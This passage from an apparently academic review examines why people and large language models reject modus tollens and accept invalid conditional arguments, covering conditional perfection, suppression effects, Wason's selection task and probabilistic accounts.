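If answer bias caused the drop on modus tollens, accuracy on modus ponens should fall too, because the right answer to both is "Yes". But between the two Mistral models, "Yes" became less likely only on modus tollens. It became more likely on modus ponens and denying the antecedent, and barely changed on affirming the consequent.

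The number of negative words cannot explain the difference either. In Wang and Shi's questions, modus ponens and modus tollens use the same conditional, and both have a negative second premise and a positive conclusion. They differ only in that the second premise affirms the "if" part of the conditional in modus ponens and denies the "then" part in modus tollens.

The Mistral results don't rule out answer bias on the Prize questions, because those questions were worded differently and given to different models. But answer bias alone doesn't explain why the bias was always towards "No". One possible reason is that written logic exercises often ask readers to spot a bad argument, so "No" may be a good guess when a text asks "Is the conclusion correct?" Larger models would be more likely to learn this pattern.

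### Stored knowledge against the premises

A model answers using both what it learned from its training text and the information in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, so they do worse when the two conflict. They call this a strong prior. In Memo Trap, one of the Prize tasks, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder", the ending in their training text.

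This could also affect the pet-and-dog question. A model that has learned more about pets may give less weight to the premise that if John has a pet, he has a dog. Without that premise, John could have no dog and still have a pet, so "No" becomes a reasonable answer.

*Rarely a problem?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) seemed to show the same kind of conflict with the word "few". Michaelov and Bergen tested 22 models on 960 sentences, including "Most squirrels gather nuts", "Few squirrels gather nuts", and versions of both ending in "nails". They counted a model as correct if it gave "nuts" a higher probability than "nails" after "most", and a lower one after "few". As models grew, they generally got better after "most" and worse after "few". No model got both members of a pair right more than about 5% of the time. Michaelov and Bergen concluded that larger models were becoming more sensitive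 to what is typical, such as squirrels gathering nuts, while remaining almost insensitive to "few".

People's first reactions look similar to the larger models' errors. Michaelov and Bergen took their sentences from an experiment that measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is stronger for unexpected words. "Few farmers grow crops" produced a weaker response than "Few farmers grow worms", even though participants judged it less plausible when they had time to think. Larger models may therefore be getting better at predicting what people expect to hear next, rather than what they would accept on reflection.

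Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities. When Gupta removed the quantifier, leaving "squirrels gather", the scores followed almost the same curves. The test was therefore measuring which ending is more typical, so it didn't show that understanding of "few" was getting worse.

Gupta then kept the ending fixed and changed the quantifier. A model should give "mail" a lower probability after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry". Models improved with size on this test, although the largest GPT-3 model reached only about 61%. But another of Gupta's measures showed understanding of "most" getting worse with size.

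Both studies support the idea that larger models more strongly predict words that fit typical facts. Gupta's result shows why this can be mistaken for a loss of understanding. Treating "Few squirrels gather nails" as the right answer is also a problem because, although it is true, hardly anyone would say it. A model that understood "few" perfectly could still assign "nuts" a higher probability.

The strong-prior explanation predicts that models will do better on modus tollens when the first premise is believable, as in "If John has a dog, then John has a pet", and that the problem will disappear when the content is neutral or made up. Wang and Shi's results count against this as a full explanation. They chose everyday content that doesn't conflict with common knowledge, such as watching a show or reading a book, and the larger Mistral model still did very badly on modus tollens. When they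 used sentences with nonsense words, such as "Neva is balaring a montery", the differences between argument forms remained broadly similar.

Strong priors affect other tasks, and greater scale hasn't reliably fixed the problem. GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In 2025, Gema and colleagues found that with longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap but better on a task that redefined familiar symbols.

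### Predictions that separate the explanations

The first three columns of predictions cover the range of model sizes over which modus tollens accuracy falls, and the last covers sizes beyond that range. The predictions for the distractor task assume the rule of matching the second premise to the "if" part.

| Explanation | MP with the same content | Invalid arguments (AC and DA) | MT with nonsense words | MT in still larger models |
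| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Stays high, as in people | More "Yes" answers, as in people | Still falls | Levels off near the rate in human text |
| Distractor task | Stays high or improves | Mostly correct "No" answers | Still falls | Recovers |
| Answer bias | Falls too | Accuracy rises | Still falls if the question is the same | Could go either way |
| Strong prior | Falls if the conditional is hard to believe | "Yes" if the conclusion is believable | Does not fall | Stays low unless models learn to put the prompt first |

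## When people hear "if" as "if and only if"

If large language models copy people's mistakes, it matters which human answers are mistakes. People often accept affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA), although both are invalid. But "if" can mean "if and only if" in conversation, so some people may be reasoning correctly from that stronger premise.

### The lawn-mowing promise

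In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the promise "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars." Listeners tend to conclude that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. Together, the promise and this conclusion mean "I will give you five dollars if and only if you mow the lawn." Geis and Zwicky called this strengthening "conditional perfection."

The "only if" half isn't part of the literal meaning of "if", because a speaker can take it back without contradiction. In an example from *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals*, a speaker who has offered five dollars for one thing adds that cleaning up the garage will earn five dollars too.

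Hearing "if" as "if and only if" resembles hearing "some" as "some but not all", but the same explanation doesn't work for both. With "some", the listener rules out the stronger alternative "all". With "if", the obvious stronger alternative is "if and only if" itself. Evcen, Bale and Barner point out in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives* that ruling this out would mean mowing the lawn is not the only way to get the money, which is the opposite of perfection.

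The linguist Laurence Horn proposed a different alternative: "I will give you five dollars no matter what." A speaker who could truthfully say this would have no reason to mention the lawn, so the listener concludes that the money isn't guaranteed. Kai von Fintel, another linguist, objected that this conclusion is too weak, because it means only that there is at least one case in which the listener gets no money. That case might be doing no chores at all, with washing the dishes still earning five dollars.

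Von Fintel's own proposal, the exhaustivity account, is that listeners perfect a conditional when they take it as a complete answer to a question. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, set out the reasoning, which goes like this for the lawn promise:

1. The listener wants to know how to earn five dollars and takes the promise as a complete answer.
2. A complete answer would have mentioned washing the dishes if that also earned five dollars. So the speaker can't truthfully say, "If you wash the dishes, I will give you five dollars."
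3. The speaker knows which chores earn money, so that conditional is false. If the listener washes the dishes instead, there will be no five dollars.
4. The same goes for every other alternative to mowing the lawn, including doing nothing. So if the listener doesn't mow the lawn, there will be no five dollars.

The third step doesn't work with the material conditional, because denying the dishes conditional would then imply that the listener is in fact going to wash the dishes. Evcen and colleagues instead use an account by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his account, "if r, then q" is true when q is true in the closest possible situation in which r is true. In that situation q must be either true or false, so if "if r, then q" is false, "if r, then not q" is true. Writing Stalnaker's conditional as ">", we get

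$$\neg(r > q) \;\Rightarrow\; (r > \neg q)$$

### Conditionals that resist perfection

Nobody takes "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the oven is empty if they aren't hungry. The pizza is there either way, and the "if" part only indicates when the information might be useful. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after a similar example about biscuits. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on both this type and the lawn type.

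Background knowledge can also keep people from hearing "if" as "if and only if". People who hear "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go up" don't conclude that coffee is the only cause, because they know of others.

Whether people hear "if" as "if and only if" also depends on the speaker's purpose. A promise is meant to get the listener to do something, so it would be pointless if the reward came anyway. *Discourse Conditions for Conditional Perfection* notes that this reading, called perfection, is reliable in inducements such as promises, varies in assertions, and is absent in advice. It proposes that perfection requires the speaker to give a complete list of conditions and to be in a good position to do so. Someone making a promise sets the conditions, so they can easily meet both requirements.

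### How perfection changes the four arguments

We can add a column for "if and only if" to the truth table for the wedding example, in which Sue was there if Mary was.

| What happened | If Mary was there, Sue was | Mary was there if and only if Sue was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both came | true | true |
| Only Mary came | false | false |
| Only Sue came | true | false |
| Neither came | true | true |

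Perfection removes one possibility, that Sue came without Mary, which was the only counterexample to AC and DA. Without that possibility, if Sue came, Mary came too, so AC is valid. If Mary did not come, neither did Sue, so DA is also valid.

Someone who accepts AC on this reading has therefore reasoned validly. They may still have made a mistake of interpretation, by misunderstanding the speaker or ignoring a test's instruction to take "if" literally.

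### How often people accept each argument

Experimenters usually give people the premises and ask whether the conclusion follows. The table shows how often people accepted each form in three sets of results. The first set contains approximate rates that *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites from earlier research. The other two come from *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, which compares its own participants with those of an earlier study. That paper reports correct answers, which are converted to acceptance rates for AC and DA in the table.

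| People accepting the conclusion (%) | MP | MT | AC | DA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates cited in the mathematics study | 100 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Earlier study cited in the pain study | 97 | 72 | 63 | 55 |
| The pain study's own participants | 94 | 59 | 82 | 44 |

Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens (MP). Fewer people accept modus tollens (MT), and in two of the three rows they accept it less often than affirming the consequent (AC), which is invalid. Wang and Shi measured similar rates. Cariani and Rips also averaged results from seven older experiments with abstract or arbitrary content, and found that people accepted MP more often than MT.

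The exact rates depend on the material and on negation. The pain study had only two questions of each form, so its rates are the least precise. Schroyens, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle (2001), in *The processing of negations in conditional reasoning*, combined many experiments and found that negating the part of the conditional that the conclusion is about affects AC as well as DA and MT.

### Does the conversation change what people infer?

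If the exhaustivity account is right, people should perfect a conditional more often when it answers a question about how the consequent could come about, and less often when the speaker doesn't know all the alternatives. Evcen and colleagues tested both predictions with short videos. A character called Mary presses a red, a blue and an orange button, each of which plays an animal sound that only she can hear. Someone asks her a question, and she replies, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants then say whether the orange button plays a dog barking too. "No" indicates the perfected reading and "Can't tell" the literal one.

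When the question was which of the buttons would play a dog sound, 65% of answers were "No". When it was what would happen if someone pressed the blue button, only 22% were. In another experiment, 72% of answers were "No" when Mary had listened to all three buttons, but only 21% when she had listened to two and didn't know what the orange one played. (These figures leave out a few "Yes" answers.)

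These large effects count against Horn's account. If he were right, people could conclude that at least one of the other two buttons doesn't bark, but not that the orange one doesn't. Two other wordings of the question, "what buttons" and "which buttons", produced even more "No" answers (86% and 77%), so the result probably isn't due to "which of these buttons" suggesting that only one button barked.

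But the videos don't use any of the four arguments. Cariani and Rips used them in experiments with about 32 students each and found a much smaller effect. In their stories Mary says, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." For AC, participants learn that John did well and decide whether Mary's statement implies that he understood Chapter 5. Asking Mary for all the ways John could have done well didn't reliably make people accept AC or DA more often, even when the story added that she knew all the ways and was willing to share them. Acceptance clearly rose only when Mary said that understanding Chapter 5 was the only way, or that she was listing all the ways.

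Most participants seem not to have taken the first step in this reasoning. In a further experiment, Cariani and Rips asked whether Mary's answer had mentioned all the ways, and participants said yes on only 14.5% of trials. Yet in their first experiment, where someone asked Mary whether John did well, people accepted AC more than half the time and DA about half the time. If so few people took the conditional as a complete answer, most of this acceptance probably had another cause. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments with different questions.

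Evcen and colleagues suggest that their task was easier because people judged a fact about a button rather than what a statement implied. Having only three buttons may also have made a complete answer seem more likely. But Cariani and Rips found that acceptance was no higher in stories that named the alternatives, such as two brands of fertilizer, than in stories that left them open.

An earlier experiment by Farr on seafood prices had seemed to support the account more strongly. An eel and a pike each sold for 2.50 euros. One character asked when she would get 2.50 euros, and another replied, "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros." People judged this reply insufficient more often than they did when the question was what happens if she sells an eel. Cariani and Rips object that people could have judged the reply incomplete because it left out the pike, without hearing "if" as "only if".

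### Which reading comes first?

On the standard account, a listener first works out the literal meaning of a conditional and then strengthens it to "if and only if", which should take time and effort. Evcen and Barner's *Already Perfect* argues that listeners instead start with the stronger, "perfected" reading and fall back on the literal one when the context requires it.

In *Conditional inferences are derived without delay*, Evcen and Barner asked participants to judge sentences against pictures. In the critical pictures the antecedent was false and the consequent true, the one combination on which the literal and perfected readings disagree. Participants gave perfected answers faster than literal ones. In some of the experiments they also had to remember a pattern of dots, which left less attention for working out meanings. Under this load, 92% of answers to ordinary conditionals fitted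 the perfected reading. For biscuit conditionals, where the literal reading is the sensible one, only 41% of answers were literal, compared with 60% to 80% in the experiments without the dots.

Much of this evidence comes from biscuit conditionals, which may not be a fair test of the literal reading. Morosi and colleagues note that most theories treat "there is pizza whether or not you're hungry" as an inference that goes beyond the literal meaning. People may therefore be slow with these sentences for a reason that doesn't apply to other conditionals. The memory results also have a weakness, because a harder dot pattern had no more effect than an easy one. But people without the memory task gave more literal answers to ordinary conditionals too, which we would expect if the literal reading takes effort.

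Children's answers support the same conclusion. Evcen and Barner report in *Preschoolers Compute Literal and Pragmatic Meanings of Conditionals with Contextual Support* that earlier studies found children aged 7 to 12 struggle to reach the literal reading of sentences such as "If you eat your broccoli, you'll get a candy." If perfection were an extra step, we might expect children to struggle with the perfected reading instead. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* describes a similar argument by Noveck and colleagues, who doubt that perfection enriches the literal meaning at all because it takes no extra effort.

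### Do people who accept AC really mean "if and only if"?

Someone who hears "if" as "if and only if" should accept AC, but people could also accept it for other reasons. In *If and only if people were logical!*, Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues (2022) tested whether people hear "if" this way by giving some people arguments that began with "if" and others the same arguments with "if and only if". If they do, nearly everyone should accept AC in both versions.

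One experiment used letters, as in "If there is a C, then there is a U." Another used everyday causes and effects, some with few counterexamples and some with many. For example, it is hard to think how John's fingerprints could get on a glass unless he touched it with bare hands, but a car can slow down for many reasons other than braking. The table shows how often people accepted AC.

| People accepting AC (%) | "If" | "If and only if" |
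| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 43.5 | 46.1 |
| Everyday causes, many counterexamples | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| Everyday causes, few counterexamples | 90.4 | 93.7 |

When the arguments used letters, the wording made little difference. People rejected AC more than half the time even when the words "if and only if" made it valid, so the similar results can't be explained by everyone hearing "if" that way. Of the 100 participants, 40 consistently accepted AC and 52 consistently rejected it, and both patterns appeared with both wordings. Blochowiak and colleagues conclude that people were following a fixed strategy for arguments whose second premise matches the "then" part of the first. So on abstract puzzles, whether someone accepts AC is poor evidence of whether they read "if" literally or as "if and only if".

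The everyday results fit perfection better, since people treat "if" almost the same as "if and only if" when there are few counterexamples. But they may be relying on what they know about the world instead of what they think the speaker means. Cariani and Rips give the example of butter that melts if someone heats it. If we learned that the butter melted, most of us would conclude that someone heated it, without needing to suppose that the speaker meant "only if", because butter rarely melts any other way.

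Blochowiak and colleagues also measured reading times, expecting people who perfect a conditional to slow down at the second premise of AC. With letters, the people who accepted AC showed no such delay. With everyday causes, people given "if" took about 130 milliseconds longer over that premise in AC than in MP when there were few counterexamples, but only about 28 milliseconds longer when there were many. This is weak support for perfection, because the overall test for that pattern was not statistically reliable. Treating a delay as a sign of perfection also assumes that perfection takes extra time. If Evcen and Barner are right that the perfected reading comes first, the lack of a delay is no evidence either way about whether someone has perfected the conditional.

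### Why perfection can't explain modus tollens

Perfection makes AC and DA valid and leaves MT valid. In the wedding example, the premises of MT leave only the row where neither came, whether "if" is literal or perfected. In general, strengthening a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, because the stronger premise still rules out every possibility that the weaker one did.

The table compares the results of the earlier study cited in the pain study with what we would expect if people never made reasoning errors and differed only in how they read "if". The differences show how much the "if and only if" reading leaves unexplained.

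| People accepting the conclusion (%) | MP | MT | AC | DA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone reads "if" literally | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% perfect it and 40% read it literally | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone perfects it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual results | 97 | 72 | 63 | 55 |

A mixture of the two readings predicts acceptance rates close to those observed for modus ponens, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. But modus tollens is valid on both readings, so every mixture predicts 100% acceptance, and 28% of answers rejected it.

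Whatever makes MT hard may also explain why people accept DA less often than AC. Someone who has perfected the wedding conditional also takes it to mean that if Sue was there, Mary was there. From this converse, AC takes a step of MP, while DA takes a step of MT. People who perfect the conditional could therefore still fail to accept DA because they have trouble with MT.

The same limit applies to language models. A model that accepts AC may have read "if" as "if and only if". But the larger models that answered "No" to the Prize's modus tollens questions were wrong under either reading. In the pet-and-dog question, the first premise would become "John has a pet if and only if he has a dog." John has no dog, so he still has no pet, and the right answer is still "Yes". The larger Mistral model in Wang and Shi's experiments strongly favored "No" on modus tollens, and this reading doesn't justify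 that either.

A biscuit reading could make someone reluctant to accept MT. If we hear "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" and then find the oven empty, we conclude that the speaker was wrong about the pizza, not that we aren't hungry. But this rejects the first premise, and the test for validity supposes that both premises are true. A conditional about pets and dogs also doesn't naturally suggest a biscuit reading, since having a dog is one way of having a pet. People do sometimes fail to draw valid conclusions because they doubt that the antecedent is enough for the consequent, as in Ruth Byrne's suppression experiment, but that is different from hearing "if" as "if and only if".

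## Why people hold back from modus tollens

Modus tollens is valid whether "if" means only "if" or "if and only if", yet people reject it much more often than modus ponens. They may find it difficult because it requires reasoning backwards, from the "then" part to the "if" part. They may doubt the conditional itself. Or they may take a denial, such as "Sue was not at the wedding", as a hint about what somebody expected. Each cause should produce a different pattern of answers.

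### The extra steps in modus tollens

Mental models theory attributes the difficulty to how people picture possibilities. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) explains that someone who hears "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" first pictures one possibility, in which both came, and keeps only a vague note that there are others. If they then learn that Mary came, the picture already includes Sue, so they make the modus ponens inference immediately. If they learn that Sue did not come, they have to discard the picture, and nothing seems to follow. To reach the modus tollens conclusion, they must fill in the possibilities they skipped, which are that neither came and that Sue came alone. Only the first is consistent with Sue's absence, so Mary wasn't there.

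Other psychologists think the mind has a built-in rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens. People would then have to reach the modus tollens conclusion indirectly, by supposing that Mary came and finding a contradiction. Both theories predict that some people will stop early and answer that nothing follows.

The wording of a conditional also affects how difficult MT is. "Mary was at the wedding only if Sue was" is logically equivalent to the original sentence, but it draws attention to what follows if Sue was absent. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2024) cites earlier research in which MT was easier than MP with this wording.

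Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird also looked at which combinations of arguments each person accepted across 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, leaving out anyone who rejected MP. The most common pattern was accepting all four arguments (42%), followed by accepting only the two valid ones (18%). Another 11% accepted MP alone, and 8% accepted MP and affirming the consequent (AC). So at least 19% could reason forwards from the conditional but did not draw the MT conclusion. Mental models theory fitted the results best when people wrote their own conclusions. A variant that makes forward inferences easier did better when people judged a given conclusion, and a rival theory did better when they chose from a list.

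*When are Humans Reasoning with Modus Tollens?* describes an experiment in which 56 people each answered MT questions about 12 everyday conditionals, choosing between p, not p and "nothing follows". They chose the valid conclusion, not p, 76% of the time, "nothing follows" 22% of the time, and p in only 13 of 672 answers, or 2%. People who fail at MT therefore seldom draw the opposite conclusion. But on a yes/no question like the Prize's, someone who thinks nothing follows would also answer "No".

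The response times are harder to explain with mental models theory. The median time for "nothing follows" was about a fifth longer than for the valid conclusion, but it should be shorter if people give that answer because they stop reasoning early. People answered "nothing follows" 15% of the time when the conditional expressed an obligation or a physical necessity, and 28% of the time when it merely stated a fact, such as "If Nancy rides her motorbike, then she goes to the mountains." If we learn that Nancy did not go to the mountains, we can easily imagine that she set out on her motorbike and something stopped her. Someone who answers "nothing follows" for this reason has thought of an exception to the conditional rather than stopped early.

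### Doubting the conditional

The best-known evidence that exceptions matter comes from *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (Byrne, 1989). All three groups read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish. One group read only this. Another also read that she will study there late if she has a textbook to read, which gives a second reason for being there. The third group also read that she will study there late if the library stays open, which is a requirement for studying there.

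Each group then learned one more fact, for example that she had an essay to finish, and chose what had to follow if the premises were true. The options included "She may or may not study late in the library." The results in the table, including those for denying the antecedent (DA), come from *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020).

| People drawing the conclusion (%) | MP | MT | AC | DA |
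| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay conditional only | 96 | 92 | 71 | 46 |
| With the textbook conditional | 96 | 96 | 13 | 4 |
| With the library conditional | 38 | 33 | 54 | 63 |

The textbook conditional almost eliminated the two invalid inferences. If she is in the library, she may be there to read a textbook, so few people concluded that she has an essay. The library conditional reduced the two valid inferences by nearly 60 percentage points each, an effect psychologists call suppression. If she isn't studying there, she may still have an essay but have found the doors locked.

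In standard logic, adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. Cariani and Rips (2015), in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, found suppression even when they told people to decide whether the conclusion "logically follows" and explained what that meant. This suggests that suppression doesn't happen just because people judge what is likely instead of what follows.

They propose that the situations a conditional covers depend on the conversation. At first, the conditional about the essay covers ordinary evenings, when the library is open. Mentioning opening hours extends it to evenings when the library is closed, so it is no longer true of every evening it covers. People can therefore agree that MP is a valid form and still reject the conclusion, because they no longer accept the premise as they now understand it. Bonnefon and Hilton (2002), in *The suppression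 of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning*, similarly propose that people take the mention of a requirement as a hint that it might not be met.

People also doubt conditionals when nobody mentions an exception. In his textbook chapter *Deductive Reasoning*, Evans compares the promise "If you wash my car, I will give you ten dollars" with the tip "If you wash Dad's car, he will give you ten dollars." The person giving the tip doesn't control Dad's money. People accept all four conditional arguments less often from tips than from promises, and the drop is significant for modus ponens.

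Doubt about the conditional can't fully explain why people reject modus tollens (MT), because it also makes them less likely to accept modus ponens (MP). In ordinary experiments, almost everyone accepts MP but many of the same people reject MT, which fits better with MT being harder. The larger Mistral model in Wang and Shi's experiments likewise did well on MP and very badly on MT. Doubt about the conditionals should have lowered its MP score too.

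The difficulty of modus tollens also varies. In Byrne's first group, 92% drew the conclusion, compared with 38% and 56% of people in two experiments that used the arbitrary conditional "If Mary is in Dublin, then Joe is in Limerick". The inference is probably easier when a story connects the two parts of the conditional, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

### What a denial suggests

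People normally deny something only if somebody might have believed it. "I didn't drive to work" sounds natural from someone who usually drives, but odd from someone who always takes the train. In *Modus Tollens, Modus Shmollens*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2007) predicted that this habit would lead people to infer p from "if p then q" and "not q", which is the opposite of the valid conclusion. They call this inference "modus shmollens".

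In one of their examples, Carole and Didier are eating soup. Generally, if a soup tastes like garlic, there is garlic in it. Carole tells Didier that there is no garlic in the soup. Presumably she says so because Didier thought there was some, and the obvious reason for thinking so is that the soup tastes like garlic.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert gave four such problems to 60 students. The problems differed in whether they stated the conditional and in whether the second premise was a plain sentence or something one character told another. The students rated the conclusion p from 1 (absolutely incorrect) to 5 (absolutely correct), and the table shows how often they gave it a 4 or 5.

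| People accepting p (%) | "Not q" as a plain sentence | One character tells another "not q" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional left out | 12 | 19 |
| Conditional stated | 28 | 55 |

A second experiment, with 45 students, found a smaller effect, with 31% accepting p when a character made the denial and 15% when it was a plain sentence. The students also said whether, according to the speaker, the listener had believed q. They accepted p in 33% of the answers where they said yes and 15% of the others. This supports the proposed explanation, although students who recognised the hint still did not accept p two-thirds of the time.

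The conclusion is more reasonable than it looks, because "generally speaking" allows exceptions. A soup can taste like garlic (p) without containing any ("not q"), so both can be true. The task was also to judge how correct the conclusion seemed, not whether it had to be true. In all the conditionals, p was a sign of q, as a taste is a sign of an ingredient. The effect may be weaker with other kinds of conditional.

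According to the Prize's organisers, large models wrongly conclude that John has a pet because he doesn't have a dog. Modus shmollens is the closest human parallel to this mistake, and the premise "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" even makes the pet a reason to expect a dog. But the Prize question lists its premises as numbered statements, with no speaker or listener, and people seldom draw this inference from plain sentences. This is speculation, but a language model might still draw it because much of its training text consists of people denying what others believe.

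### Does Wason's selection task show a failure of modus tollens?

The Prize's organisers supported their claim that people misapply MT by citing a 1968 paper by the psychologist Peter Wason. That paper concerns a different task, in which people choose evidence for testing a conditional. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) describes the standard version. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards on the table show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

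The right answer is the D and the 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side isn't a 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side is a D. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that only D cards have a 3. In the form "if p then q", D is p, 3 is q and 7 is a case of not q.

The next table combines 228 experiments. Its columns cover abstract rules, such as the one about letters and numbers; everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport; and rules about what people are allowed to do. The percentages are shares of the four combinations listed.

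| Cards chosen (%) | Abstract rules | Everyday rules | Rules about what is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p only | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| p and q | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| p, q and not q | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| p and not q (correct) | 19 | 29 | 64 |

One possible explanation for these results is that people fail to apply MT. Anyone who applies MT to the rule and the 7 will conclude that there is no D on the other side, and should want to check. *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task* attributes a similar account to Lance Rips. Research on language models has adopted the same explanation. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the task as requiring both MP and MT, and concludes that people fail to apply MT unless the problem has a particular kind of content.

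But failing to choose the 7 card is different from drawing a wrong conclusion from it. In a modus tollens argument we assume that the conditional is true, while in Wason's task people have to decide how to test whether it is. Evans notes that the task therefore involves hypothesis testing as well as deduction. The results also differ too much for difficulty with modus tollens to be the main cause of failure on the card task. With abstract material, about 60% of people accept modus tollens when they see the whole argument, but only about 19% choose the right cards.

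When the rule is changed to "If a card has a G on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other," most people correctly choose the G and the 4. The consequent is now "not a 4", so the 4 is the card to which MT applies. If people couldn't apply MT, they should still have left the 4 alone. Evans explains the result by matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions.

In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue that people choose cards by working out which consequences of the rule seem relevant. If so, their choices depend on how they understand the rule, and they may never reason about the 7. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) conclude that researchers have "grossly overestimated" the task's value for studying inference.

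People's success with rules about what is allowed isn't clear evidence about MT either. Given the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, participants look for people who may be breaking it and don't have to decide whether it is true, so the task has changed along with the content. Wason's task shows that people often overlook evidence that could refute a rule, but experiments that present the MT argument itself are much better evidence that people find MT hard.

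### Judging how likely the conclusion is

Perhaps people who reject modus tollens aren't attempting deduction. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000), in *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*, propose that people accept each argument to the extent that its second premise makes its conclusion probable. This depends on only three numbers: a, the probability of p; b, the probability of q; and e, the probability of an exception, meaning that q is false given that p is true.

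$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{MP} &= P(q \mid p) = 1-e\\
\text{MT} &= P(\text{not } p \mid \text{not } q) = 1-\frac{ae}{1-b}\\
\text{AC} &= P(p \mid q) = \frac{a(1-e)}{b}\\
\text{DA} &= P(\text{not } q \mid \text{not } p) = \frac{1-b-ae}{1-a}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the formula for MT, 1 − b is the probability that q is false, and ae is the probability that q is false but p is true. Dividing ae by 1 − b gives the share of not-q cases in which the MT conclusion is wrong.

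If there are no exceptions, e is 0 and both MP and MT are certain. If there are exceptions, MT is weaker than MP only when ae/(1 − b) is greater than e. Dividing both sides by e and rearranging reduces this condition to a + b > 1. The account therefore makes MT weaker than MP only when p and q are common enough.

Oaksford and colleagues suggest that people may treat p and q as more common than they usually are, because a conditional comes to mind when it is likely to be useful. In a kitchen, we seldom think about whether donkeys are stubborn, but we might on a farm, where we are likely to meet one. Treating p and q as more common could push a + b above 1.

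Their account also explains an effect of negation. In their analysis of seven earlier studies, people accepted MT 71% of the time when its conclusion was negative and 38% when it was affirmative. "She was not driving a Mercedes" covers every other make of car, so it is usually more probable than "She was driving a Mercedes." In an experiment with everyday rules, people rated MT higher when its conclusion was probable to begin with (2.3 against 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5). When another experiment removed both exceptions and the need to handle negations, people drew MT as easily as MP. We would also expect this last result if negations simply make MT harder to work out.

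The formulas don't fit the usual acceptance rates well. In the study where people accepted MP 97% of the time, MT 72% and AC 63%, treating these rates as probabilities gives e = 0.03, a ≈ 0.61 and b ≈ 0.93. People should then accept DA about 12% of the time, but they accepted it 55% of the time. Averages over many people and conditionals needn't follow the formulas exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that probability alone doesn't explain why people reject MT in these experiments.

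Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird make a less convincing objection, that the probabilistic account treats the four inferences as independent when people's answers to them are linked. The account's formulas would produce linked answers if people disagreed about how common p, q and exceptions are, because e appears in all four formulas and a and b each appear in three.

### The pet-and-dog question in numbers

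The first premise of the Prize's published example is "If John has a pet, then John has a dog", which anyone who knows a cat owner may doubt. Suppose that 60% of people have a pet, that half of those have a dog, and that nobody else does. These figures are invented, but they show what would happen if a reader answered from everyday knowledge. Out of 100 people, we have:

| | Has a dog | Has no dog |
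| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a pet | 30 | 30 |
| Has no pet | 0 | 40 |

So a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and e = 0.5. We can read the probabilities from the table. The last column removes the 30 people who have a pet but no dog, because assuming the conditional is true rules them out.

| Argument | What we count | From everyday knowledge | Assuming the conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP | Pet owners who have a dog | 30 of 60 = 0.50 | 30 of 30 = 1 |
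| MT | People without a dog who have no pet | 40 of 70 = 0.57 | 40 of 40 = 1 |
| AC | Dog owners who have a pet | 30 of 30 = 1 | 30 of 30 = 1 |
| DA | People without a pet who have no dog | 40 of 40 = 1 | 40 of 40 = 1 |

Judged by everyday knowledge, the two valid arguments are weak and the conclusions of the two invalid ones are certain. Affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA) give certain conclusions because every dog is a pet in this example, which isn't stated in the premises. Modus tollens (MT) is slightly stronger than modus ponens (MP) because a + b is 0.9, which is less than 1.

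A reader who wants certainty could therefore reasonably answer "No" to the Prize question, because 30 of the 70 people without a dog have some other pet. A reader who wants only the more likely answer would narrowly favor "Yes". If 80% of people had a pet and half of those had a dog, only 20 of the 60 people without a dog would have no pet. The probability of the MT conclusion would then drop to 0.33, and "No" would be the more likely answer. In both cases the MP conclusion has a probability of 0.50, so the same reader should be equally unsure about it. A model that confidently accepted MP about pets and dogs but rejected MT would not be answering from these probabilities.

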